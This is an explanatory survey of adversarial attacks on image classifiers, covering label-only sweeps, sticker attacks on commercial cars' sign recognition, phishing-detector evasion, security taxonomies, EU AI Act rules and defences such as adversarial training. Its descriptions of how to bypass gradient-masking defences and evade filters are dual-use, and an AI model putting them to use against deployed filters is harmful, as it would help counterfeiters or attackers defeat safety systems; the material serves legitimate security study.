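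Many systems use several models in series. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection, whose layers mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks on a large scale, including those that rely on repeated queries, and few events reach the deep networks at the bottom. The outcome depends on several layers and doesn't appear immediately, which is a serious obstacle to a sweep because the attacker needs to know which altered copy changed the answer.

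An attack also has to get past every layer. A picture with an 80% chance of passing each of four layers would pass all four 41% of the time if the layers failed independently. In practice, models often fail on the same pictures, so the real chance could be higher. *Keep on Swimming* (Collado and Stangl, 2024) describes an attack on image systems with several models that works when the attacker knows only part of the system. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 25% for earlier methods, so adding models does not by itself protect a system.

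Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial phishing detector whose operator has experts check the web pages that the model is uncertain about. A label-only sweep is badly suited to such a system because it ends right beside the boundary, where the model is least certain. The expert then sees an obvious phishing page, because the attacker made the change invisible to people. An attacker with a larger budget could move further past the boundary, but without scores it is hard to tell how far is enough.

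### Stickers on road signs

To attack a road sign classifier, the attacker has to change a physical object that a camera then photographs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six research projects from 2017 to 2024 that used stickers or printed posters, either to hide a real sign from a detector or to make the detector report a sign that wasn't there. Only two of the six included a test on a commercial car, and each used a single car model.

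Wang and colleagues tried the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests. The original teams had not released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with those teams' advice. They computed stickers for each attack on two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and put them on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They drove four recent cars from best-selling US brands past the signs. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, giving five combinations of car and sign and 30 set-ups in total.

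| Attack | Success on the model it was built for | Success on other research models | Set-ups that worked on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ (2018) | 63.5% | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 60.5% | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 98.8% | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The first two columns of percentages come from the original papers, where the average transfer rate was 51.6%. On the commercial cars it was 6.7%. The cars recognised every unaltered sign, so poor cameras were not the reason. FTE failed every time on these cars, although it had transferred best between research models and had worked on one unnamed car in its designers' own test.

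Both successful attacks were on the stop sign and the same car, and each worked in all three runs. The RP₂ sticker worked when Wang and colleagues computed it using Faster R-CNN as the substitute model but failed when they used YOLO v5, while the SIB sticker worked with YOLO v5 and failed with Faster R-CNN. An attacker could not have known in advance which stickers would work, but could rent the same car and test all six stop-sign stickers to find the two that did. The average over all cars therefore understates the danger from an attacker who can test first.

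The test conditions were easy to control but very different from ordinary traffic. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They ran each set-up three times, so they could have missed some attacks that work only part of the time. A sticker that works on half of all approaches would still fail in all three runs one time in eight. They counted an attack as successful if the car didn't display the sign to the driver, who could still see it through the windscreen.

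Wang and colleagues offer one explanation for the low success rate, which is that three of the four cars remembered a sign once they had detected it. When the researchers showed a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, these cars still reacted when they passed the place where it had been. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work throughout the approach. If the car has ten independent chances to detect the sign and the sticker works 90% of the time at each, it hides the sign on only 35% of approaches. The same memory makes a fake sign more effective, because it has to fool the detector only once. If it succeeds just 10% of the time at each of ten chances, the car will report it on 65% of approaches.

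When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results on this basis, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the model completely. However, memory doesn't explain the differences among the four cars, because the only car that any sticker fooled remembered signs, and the only car without this memory resisted every sticker. The car tests covered only hiding attacks, so the low success rate may not apply to fake signs.

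### What attackers have been found doing

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far in this section. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for attacks outside research in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from the commercial phishing detector, which had given uncertain results for 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone. Most of the pages they examined were unlike anything in the training data. Others used tricks known for decades.

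The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues reports that about 100 of this detector's 4,600 uncertain samples, or 2%, were adversarial. Attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images. The taxonomy also describes attempts to fool the face checks of ID.me, a US company that verifies people's identities online. Those attackers used masks, wigs and deepfakes, and neither group needed small perturbations.

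In a 2021 competition, contestants had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing, without an optimisation algorithm. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so using fewer queries may have taken the winners longer.

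In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 451,514 phishing pages from reports between July 2021 and July 2023. They tested research detectors that compare a page's logo or screenshot with those of known brands, then examined by hand 6,000 pages the detectors had missed, 1,000 for each of six detectors.

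For the four detectors that rely on logos, visible differences accounted for 35% to 76% of the misses. These differences included missing, outdated or differently coloured logos, and logos with extra text beside them. On the remaining pages, the logo looked much like the genuine one. Ji and colleagues suggest that some of these lookalikes may contain deliberate adversarial changes, because many scored just below the detector's threshold. Phishpedia, one of the four, has a similarity threshold of 0.83, and 190 of the 206 lookalikes they analysed for it scored between 0.6 and 0.83.

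Scores slightly below the threshold are weak evidence of deliberate tuning, because every missed logo scores below the threshold and a close copy will naturally score not far below it. All 206 lookalikes also scored under 0.7 out of 1 on structural similarity to a genuine logo. A faint perturbation of that logo would normally score much higher, although a difference in the logo's size or version could also lower the score.

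Many pages probably escaped detection without the attacker trying to evade it. When Ji and colleagues added newer logos to Phishpedia's reference list, its detection rate for brands it knew rose from 74% to 88% on the same pages. With the older list, a phisher could have avoided detection just by copying a company's current logo.

Ji and colleagues also ran their own test, in which they altered the logos of 110 brands on web pages and gave the pages misspelled addresses. Phishpedia caught 68% of the pages with the original logo and 59% of those with perturbations from gradient methods such as PGD. It caught 32% when the logo was blurred and 11% when there was no logo. Deleting the logo takes no technical skill and evaded detection far more often than the perturbations did, though a page without a logo may also fool fewer people.

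### The dispute over optimised attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker will choose the method that works with the least money and effort, and that a defender should deal with the most likely attacks first. A phisher who can beat a detector by deleting a logo has little reason to run an optimised sweep. They also found that of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

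Similar arguments appear in other areas of security. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which deals with network intrusion detectors, also states that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker could instead make random changes to a file and keep the best one. The same is true for images, since the Boundary Attack and RayS compute no gradients. Attackers who don't use gradients could therefore still be finding the decision boundary through repeated small changes. The competition teams submitted hundreds of queries.

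A more general objection to the field evidence is that it would miss successful attacks. The phishing company's experts saw only pages that the model was uncertain about, so nobody reviewed a page if an attacker had made the model confident that it was harmless. The incident database has a similar gap because it includes only attacks that somebody noticed and published. A picture with a faint perturbation looks like an ordinary picture that the classifier got wrong. To recognise the attack, the operator would need the original picture or a record of the earlier queries. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that the question in their title, whether real attackers compute gradients, is still open: "We cannot prove it (yet)."

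The objection is weaker for label-only sweeps that stop at the smallest possible change. Those pictures lie close to the boundary and should therefore appear among the uncertain cases, where the experts found only crude tricks. That finding is some evidence against the use of such sweeps. The objection is much stronger for attackers who can see scores or have a good substitute model, since they can push a picture well past the boundary.

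Ji and colleagues' sample avoids part of the problem. Security companies, banks and internet providers had reported the pages, so a page could enter the sample even if it had fooled an image classifier. But phishers had little reason to attack these research detectors, and a person inspecting a page by eye can easily miss a small perturbation. The sample shows that crude changes are common and often work, but it doesn't establish how rare sweeps are.

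The effort needed for an attack has also changed since 2023. DPAttack needs about 20 queries on a commercial service, whereas the competition winners needed 320. Liu and colleagues have released their code, so an attacker no longer needs to design the method. The query counts are not directly comparable, because the contestants had to disguise working phishing pages, while DPAttack only had to change any label on a photograph. This difference matters less for a filter with two labels, such as "allowed" and "banned", because the only wrong label for a banned picture is "allowed", which is what the attacker wants.

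## Why a flipped label is a failure of integrity

When a faint perturbation gets a banned picture through an image filter, the filter has given a wrong answer that an attacker wanted. Security specialists call this a loss of integrity. They distinguish it from a loss of confidentiality, such as a leaked password, and a loss of availability, such as a crashed server. Operators need the distinction because the tools that detect leaks and outages rarely detect wrong labels.

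### Three properties and two sets of definitions

*Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (NIST, 2004), which US federal agencies use for their definitions, defines confidentiality as "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure" and integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". A system loses availability when something disrupts access to it or its information. A hospital's patient records lose confidentiality if a thief copies them, and integrity if the thief changes the blood types in them. If a fire destroys the network cables, the records lose availability until somebody replaces the cables.

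Evasion fits the 2004 wording awkwardly. The attacker changes only their own image, which anyone may do, and does not alter anything the operator has stored. The false information is the label, which the classifier produces.

The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has a better-fitting definition of an integrity violation: deliberate interference that makes a predictive model fail at its intended task and "produce predictions that align with the adversary's objective". It does not require anyone to tamper with stored data. The taxonomy defines an availability breakdown as deliberate interference with other users' timely and reliable access to the service, and a privacy compromise as the unintended leakage of restricted or proprietary information, including training data, weights and details of the architecture.

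Vassilev and colleagues follow other machine-learning researchers in using "privacy" both for attacks that extract a model and for attacks that expose the people in its training data. They acknowledge that traditional security taxonomies use the term "confidentiality". "Privacy" may seem an odd word for a leak of model weights, since the company has lost a trade secret but no one's personal information has been exposed.

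The older word could also mislead, because engineers use "data confidentiality" for protection during training. Cryptographic methods let them train a model without anyone seeing the data. The finished model's answers may still reveal facts about the data, so a developer can keep the training confidential and still suffer a privacy compromise.

### One filter and three attackers

Suppose an online marketplace receives 1,000,000 product pictures a day, of which 1,000 show banned goods. Its filter labels each picture "allowed" or "banned". It catches 95% of the banned goods and labels 98% of all pictures correctly, so it flags about 21,000 a day, most of them by mistake. A public page lets sellers check a picture before they list it, so anyone can submit queries. Vassilev and colleagues say this kind of access is enough for attacks on all three properties.

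In model extraction, a competitor who wants the filter without paying for its development submits a large and varied collection of pictures, records the labels and trains a new network on them. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether the marketplace trained its filter on a particular private photograph. Neither attacker needs the filter to mislabel a picture, because both want the information in its answers.

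A seller of counterfeit watches only cares how the model labels one photograph. The seller makes repeated small changes to the photograph until the label changes to "allowed", then uses that version in a listing.

The third attacker wants to slow the filter down. Some networks save time by stopping early on easy pictures, and an attacker can search for pictures that keep them running to the last layer. Vassilev and colleagues call this an energy-latency attack. If the marketplace's server needs 10 milliseconds for an easy picture and 50 for a hard one, it can process 100 easy pictures a second, while only about 12 arrive. An attacker who submits 19 hard pictures a second takes up 950 milliseconds of every second, which leaves time for only five ordinary pictures, so the queue grows. If the attacker's 19 pictures had been easy, the server would have had time for 81 others. The attack does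 not work on a network that does the same amount of computation for every picture, which an attacker would have to overwhelm with the sheer number of pictures.

| | Copying the model | Passing a banned picture | Slowing the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property lost | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
| Queries | Many different pictures | Altered copies of one picture | Pictures that take long to process |
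| Who loses | The operator, or people in the training pictures | Buyers and honest sellers | Everyone waiting for an answer |
| Repair | None for what has already leaked | Correct the label and undo what followed from it | Block the costly pictures or add servers |

A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. Encrypting the weights file protects the weights from a thief who breaks into the server, but a sweep doesn't access that file. Adding servers shortens the queue, but it also answers the counterfeiter's queries faster.

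### When one attack does several kinds of harm

A sweep also leaks some information about the model. HopSkipJump, for example, estimates the gradient, which is part of what the operator hoped to keep secret by hiding the weights. But the leak is tiny. Each query reveals at most one bit about a network that may have 25 million parameters, and only about the decision boundary near one picture.

Whether this counts as a breach of confidentiality depends on the definition. In 2004, NIST described a loss of confidentiality as unauthorised disclosure. No single answer fits that description, because the operator chose to show each label to anyone who asks. The "unintended leakage" in the 2025 taxonomy is broader, because it can include what an attacker works out from many permitted answers.

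Such leakage can harm people as well as the operator. Training pictures tend to lie farther from a network's decision boundary than similar new pictures, so an attacker who measures that distance with a sweep can guess whether a photograph was in the training set. The queries look the same as the counterfeiter's, but this attacker uses only the measured distance and discards the altered pictures.

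A loss of confidentiality can also lead to a loss of integrity. The competitor's copy of the filter would give the counterfeiter an excellent substitute model for a transfer attack. Sweeps can affect availability too, though this was more likely with older methods. The Boundary Attack took about 1.2 million queries to converge, more than the marketplace receives in a day, while an attack that needs 20 queries adds no noticeable load.

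False alarms are harder to classify. Suppose the marketplace's reviewers can check 25,000 flagged pictures a day, and an attacker uploads 20,000 harmless pictures a day, each altered so that the filter labels it "banned". The filter now flags 41,000 pictures a day, so the backlog grows by 16,000 a day. After a week, 112,000 pictures are waiting, which is about four and a half days' work. Honest sellers can't get their listings approved, and the operator may switch the filter off. Each false label is an integrity violation, but to sellers the result is an outage.

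Vassilev and colleagues list evasion only under integrity. They list some kinds of poisoning under both integrity and availability, because an attacker who interferes with training can aim either to cause a few chosen errors or to make the model useless. The flood of false alarms suggests that evasion can sometimes belong under both too. The classification would then depend on who is harmed and how, not just on the attacker's technique.

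### Missed detections and mass errors

An older classification, from *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), distinguishes attacks by the number and kind of errors they cause. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues had detectors in mind, such as spam filters and network intrusion detectors. An integrity attack gets something hostile past the detector, which is a false negative. An availability attack causes so many errors that the detector becomes useless.

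The emphasis later moved towards false alarms. According to a textbook hosted by eCampusOntario, the group's 2010 paper took the view that integrity attacks raise the number of false negatives and availability attacks raise the number of false positives. In that paper, Barreno and colleagues applied their taxonomy to SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter. Such a filter can keep running and responding promptly while discarding so much genuine mail that its owner stops using it, which is hardly better for the owner than a crash.

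The counterfeit watch is an integrity violation under both schemes, but the schemes differ on a single false alarm. An attacker might offer sellers a free photograph of an ordinary kettle with a faint perturbation in it, so that a rival who uses the photograph finds the listing blocked. The older scheme has no obvious place for this incident, because the filter has not missed anything hostile and one error does not make it useless. Under the 2025 definition it is an integrity violation, because the attacker got the prediction they wanted. The same is true of an attack that makes a classifier with a thousand labels label a cat as a fox, where "missed detection" has no clear meaning.

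Counting errors also leaves out delay. A filter that labels every picture correctly but takes an hour over each fails a seller who needs an answer now. The 2025 definition of availability covers this case because it requires timely access. One advantage of the older scheme is that it draws attention to the consequences of a detector's mistakes. A marketplace with enough reviewers can tolerate 20,000 false alarms a day, but it may not be able to tolerate a hundred missed counterfeits.

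### Why the failure is hard to see

Companies usually detect a loss of availability within minutes, because a monitoring program sends regular test requests and raises an alarm if one goes unanswered. Leaks take longer to discover, but the stolen data may turn up for sale, or the logs may show someone copying files they had no reason to open. An evasion attack leaves neither kind of trace, because the service stays up, no data leaks, and the classifier returns a valid label in the usual time.

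The standard tools for protecting integrity don't help much either. Engineers check whether a file has been tampered with by computing a checksum, a short number derived from the file's contents, and comparing it with the checksum of a trusted copy. In an evasion attack, all the checksums match because the classifier received exactly the file the seller sent and the weights are the ones the engineers installed. The log also accurately records the label the classifier gave. Running the picture through the classifier again will normally give the same wrong answer. Only the correct label could expose the error, and the marketplace bought a classifier because it could not afford to have people label a million pictures a day.

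Successful evasions barely change a filter's average accuracy. Suppose they account for 100 of the million pictures it labels in a day. They make up 0.01% of the total, so they can lower the share of correct labels by at most 0.01 percentage points, from 98% to 97.99%. But if the attackers submitted 105 finished pictures to get those 100 through, they succeeded about 95% of the time. The two figures differ so much because accuracy is averaged over everybody's pictures, while the attackers' success rate covers only pictures designed to beat the filter.

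Random variation would hide such a small drop in accuracy. A filter that is right 98% of the time makes about 20,000 errors in a million pictures, and if the errors are independent, that number will typically vary by about 140 from day to day. A hundred extra errors would not stand out even if reviewers checked every picture. In practice they might check a random sample of 10,000. The standard error of the measured accuracy is then about 0.14 percentage points, which is 14 times the largest drop the attack could cause. There is also a 37% chance that the sample contains none of the evasions.

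Many operators measure accuracy on a stored set of test pictures. An evasion attack does not lower this measured accuracy, because it leaves the model unchanged and none of the attackers' pictures are in the set. Poisoning alters the model's weights, so a test on stored pictures may reveal it.

The detection rate, a narrower measure, changes more. If the 100 evasions are among the day's 1,000 banned pictures, the filter catches 95% of the other 900 and none of the evasions, so its detection rate falls from 95% to 85.5%. But to calculate that rate, the marketplace would have to find the 145 banned pictures that the filter missed, which are spread among roughly 979,000 allowed pictures. A daily random check of 10,000 allowed pictures would find one or two of them, compared with an average of one every two days before the attack. The marketplace would do better to check pictures it has other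 reasons to suspect, such as those that buyers have complained about, or to examine the queries that came before the evasion.

### From a label to a decision

A wrong label causes harm only when a person or program acts on it. At the marketplace, a program publishes any listing labeled "allowed" without checking the picture, so it treats a label that an attacker obtained with a sweep the same as one for a legitimate photograph of a kettle. Because reviewers check only the listings that the filter flags, none of them sees the attacker's listing, and buyers pay for counterfeit watches.

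The error can spread. If the marketplace checks sellers less often once they have a record of approved listings, each evasion makes the next one easier. If engineers later train a new version of the filter on past pictures and their labels, pictures of the counterfeit watches enter the training data as examples of allowed goods. An attack on one input can then change the model, as a poisoning attack does, even if the attacker never intended it.

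Correcting the label undoes only part of the damage. The marketplace can remove the listing within seconds, but it also has to trace the payments, refund the buyers, reset the seller's record and find the pictures in the training data. It can do all this only if it recorded which decisions depended on which label.

The severity of a flipped label depends mostly on the decision that follows. NIST's 2004 standard grades the potential effect of a loss of integrity on an organisation's operations, its assets or individual people as limited, serious, or severe to catastrophic. A perturbation of 8/255 that makes a photo album file a cat under "foxes" has a limited effect at most. A perturbation of the same size could let a stranger through an automated identity check, so the perturbation's norm does not measure how much harm the flipped label can do.

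### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats evasion mainly as a cybersecurity issue. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", against adversarial examples, model evasion, data poisoning, model poisoning and confidentiality attacks. The article doesn't use the word "integrity" for these attacks. Its list also omits inputs that slow a system down, though the general duty to protect performance could cover them.

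*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that a model's outputs can change unexpectedly for adversarial and non-adversarial reasons. Non-adversarial reasons include distribution shift, where the inputs a system meets in use differ from those it learned from. Article 15 of the Act has one paragraph requiring systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in their surroundings, and another requiring protection against attackers. The first duty is relevant if a smear on the lens makes a camera system misread a face, and so is the second if a carefully designed pattern on a pair of glasses does it. The operator sees the same wrong label in both cases and may not know which caused it.

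Article 15 also partly covers the spread of errors through retraining. Providers of systems that keep learning in use must limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the article calls feedback loops. Providers must also declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. As the marketplace example shows, an accuracy figure based on ordinary pictures can be correct without measuring how the system handles an attacker's pictures. The article sets no minimum for robustness and leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

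It is not entirely clear whether "unauthorised third parties" covers the counterfeiter who runs sweeps through a public page, because he is a registered user submitting pictures through the form provided for that purpose. Permission to check a picture probably does not include permission to manipulate the result, especially if the terms of use forbid it, but the article does not settle the point.

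None of this binds anybody yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it shortly before that date, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. As of December 2026, the dates are:

| System | Article 15 applies from |
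|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under the product laws in Annex I, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview of high-risk uses also includes education, recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure. It does not include filters for product pictures, so the marketplace would probably fall outside Article 15. The Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 15 and required the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the separate machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. This matters for image classifiers because a factory robot may depend on one to detect that a person has stepped too close.

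Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a face-recognition system before December 2027, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting Article 15, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption spares companies the cost of recertifying old products, but it leaves unchanged classifiers increasingly exposed as evasion attacks improve. It may also discourage fixes, since a company that redesigned its model to resist these attacks could lose the exemption.

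Providers also have little guidance on how much protection is enough. The law presumes that a system complies if it follows harmonised standards, which two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing at the Commission's request. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. No harmonised standard yet specifies which attacks the maker of an image classifier should try, what perturbation budget to use, or how many successful attacks are too many.

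### NIST's draft of November 2026

In the United States, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft new edition of their taxonomy on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. These taxonomies are voluntary guidance, but they give companies and regulators a shared vocabulary. NIST (2026) announced the draft as a "Super Intelligence" report focused on attacks on agentic systems, meaning models that take actions such as browsing the web or running commands.

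The 2025 edition had one index of attacks for predictive AI, which includes image classifiers, and another for generative AI. The announcement of the new draft mentions an index for "SI" attacks and a new one for agentic attacks, but none specifically for predictive models. The draft's keywords still include evasion, data poisoning and privacy breaches, and according to its abstract it still covers the "key types" of machine-learning methods. This suggests that the draft still covers the subject, but doesn't show how much of the detailed treatment of classifiers remains. The 2025 edition is still the latest finished version, and under its definitions a successful evasion of an image classifier is an integrity violation.

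## Training, certifying and testing classifiers against small changes

Developers usually harden a classifier by training it on images altered by attacks. Testing how well this worked is harder, because a classifier that withstands a weak attack may still fail against a stronger one. Researchers have broken many published defences by using stronger attacks than the designers had used.

The standard measure is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly under every attack tried within a given perturbation budget. Suppose a classifier labels 100 unaltered pictures correctly, but one attack makes it mislabel pictures 1 to 30 and another makes it mislabel pictures 21 to 50. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 70%, but the robust accuracy is 50%. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting picture by picture because it is otherwise hard to compare two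 defences that each do well against a different attack.

### Accuracy at every budget

Accuracy measured at only one budget can be misleading, so testers raise ε from zero and plot the accuracy at each value. Suppose a classifier mislabels one of five unaltered test pictures, and an attack makes it mislabel the other four with changes of 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 steps on the 255-point scale.

| ε, in steps | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
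|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

DeepFool searches for the smallest change, so it gives the whole curve in one run per picture. With PGD, the tester has to repeat the attack for each ε, or use binary search to find the smallest ε at which the attack changes the prediction for each picture.

The curve also shows whether the attack is working properly. A larger budget allows everything that a smaller one does, so accuracy should never rise with ε. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than chance. Carlini and colleagues take a curve that levels off well above chance as a sign that the tester has applied the attack incorrectly.

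Every point on the curve is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because each flipped label proves that the classifier can fail within that budget, and the attack may have missed other adversarial examples. In the example, a better attack might flip the last picture with 5 steps instead of 12, which would lower the robust accuracy at 8 steps from 20% to zero. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender has to show that no method does.

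### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, is the best-known case of a failed attack that proved little. It changes how a network turns its scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature. A developer trains one network at a high temperature, then trains a second network of the same design at the same temperature to reproduce the first network's probabilities. The developer then deploys the second network with T set to 1.

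Gradient attacks on ordinary networks succeeded nearly 100% of the time, but on distilled networks their success rate fell to 0.5%. Numerical rounding caused this drop. During training, the second network learns scores large enough to give confident answers after division by T. In use, the scores are no longer divided, so they are T times larger. Suppose T was 50 and the correct label led its only rival by 5 after the division, which gives it a probability of 99.3%. Without the division, the lead is 250 and the rival's probability is about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the usual loss is a sum of terms proportional to the probabilities of the wrong labels, so it becomes zero too. It then gives an attacker no direction to follow, although the decision boundary may be as close as before.

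Other researchers soon took the gradient of the scores instead of the loss, and the success rate returned to nearly 100%. Brendel and colleagues later ran the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, on ordinary and distilled networks. On handwritten digits, the typical change to a pixel value was 15.3 steps for the ordinary network and 16.5 for the distilled one. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.60 steps for the ordinary network and 0.92 for the distilled one. That is about 50% larger, so distillation may have moved the boundary a little, but both changes are tiny, at less than one step.

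### Defences that spoil the gradient

A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all presented as resistant to an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven depended on masked gradients, which the researchers call obfuscated when the defence's design causes the masking.

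They found three causes and a way around each. Some defences include a step such as rounding, which has no useful gradient because its output stays constant and then jumps. The attacker runs the real defence to get the network's answer, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, but it is good enough over many attack steps.

Other defences change the picture at random before classifying it, so that a gradient computed for one random change is wrong for the next. The attacker gets around this by averaging the gradient over many random changes. A third group repeats a computation so many times that the gradient shrinks almost to zero or becomes extremely large. The attacker then rewrites the problem in different variables, for which the gradient doesn't have this problem.

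With these methods, four of the seven defences fell to 0% accuracy, two to 5% and 9%, and one only to 55%. Each defence was tested alone, although three had been proposed for use in combination with adversarial training (training on attacked pictures). The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, and the other kept 15% at half that budget.

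Athalye and colleagues also list results that should make a tester suspicious, such as PGD failing to beat the single-step method, or an attacker with full knowledge of the model failing to beat one who sees only its answers. If 100,000 random perturbations turn up an adversarial example that a gradient attack missed, the gradient attack is not working properly. Carlini and colleagues add a check with the Boundary Attack or another label-only method, because a defence has fewer ways to disrupt these methods by accident.

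### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The tests were still too weak. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences and reduced the accuracy of every one below its published figure, most of them to the level of an undefended network.

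Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than those the designers had tried. Many designers had taken an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without adjusting it to their own. Others had the attacker maximise a quantity that did not correspond to a wrong label, so even finding the maximum might not have fooled the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues typically found the one or two parts on which a complicated defence depended and attacked those. They concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because no single method would have beaten all thirteen defences.

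Researchers still needed a common test, and most now use AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, one attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries. The tester doesn't have to choose any settings. The improved PGD starts with steps twice the size of the largest allowed change. When progress slows, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far.

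One of the two versions also replaces the usual loss with a ratio:

−(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The ratio divides the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 50 leaves the ratio unchanged, so the scaling of scores behind defensive distillation has no effect on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two, the robust accuracy they measured was lower than the designers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and say designers should add attacks of their own.

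AI may yet overturn the conclusion about automation. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI models can break published defences by themselves. Automated attacks cut the accuracy of one defence in a practice set from 93% to almost zero, but did not lower the accuracy of others. Those results date from early 2025, so they probably understate what current models can do.

### Training on attacked pictures

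Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ to make the average loss on the training pictures small. Adversarial training makes the loss small for the worst allowed version of each picture:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The developer takes a small batch of training pictures and approximates the inner maximum by running PGD on each picture to find a perturbation δ that makes the loss L large. The developer then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed pictures, which keep their correct labels, and moves on to the next batch. Each adjustment changes which perturbations make the loss large, so PGD has to find new ones each time.

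For a linear classifier, the inner maximum can be solved exactly. The worst perturbation reduces the correct label's lead by ε‖w‖₁, as in the linear argument, so adversarial training amounts to ordinary training with that amount subtracted from every lead. The classifier does best if it puts weight only on pixel values that contribute more than an attacker can take away.

### Why ordinary accuracy falls

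That subtraction also explains why hardened networks make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. Suppose each of 1,000 pixel values averages 0.02 above mid-grey in one class and 0.02 below it in the other, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. A classifier that adds up these values is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255, or 0.031, can push the averages past mid-grey to the wrong side, which cuts accuracy to about 4%. Adversarial training therefore trains the network to ignore these values. If the only other clue is a visible shape that gives the right label 90% of the time, the hardened network's accuracy on unaltered pictures is 90%.

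The faint values in this example are non-robust features of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues described. Real pictures are more complicated, but hardened networks nearly always lose some accuracy on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 hardened models from the RobustBench ranking with ordinary ones. On average, the hardened models were less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. For about half of the 184 models compared this way, Bunzel had to use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap was 14.0 points. Two hardened models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by about 0.4 points.

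### The cost of training

Adversarial training with a ten-step PGD attack needs roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training on the same pictures, because each adjustment to the network takes ten forward and backward passes for the attack and one more for the adjustment itself. *Generalist++* (2025) cut the attack from ten steps to three for ImageNet to save computation, and the four hardened ImageNet networks that Reznik and colleagues tested had also trained on three-step attacks.

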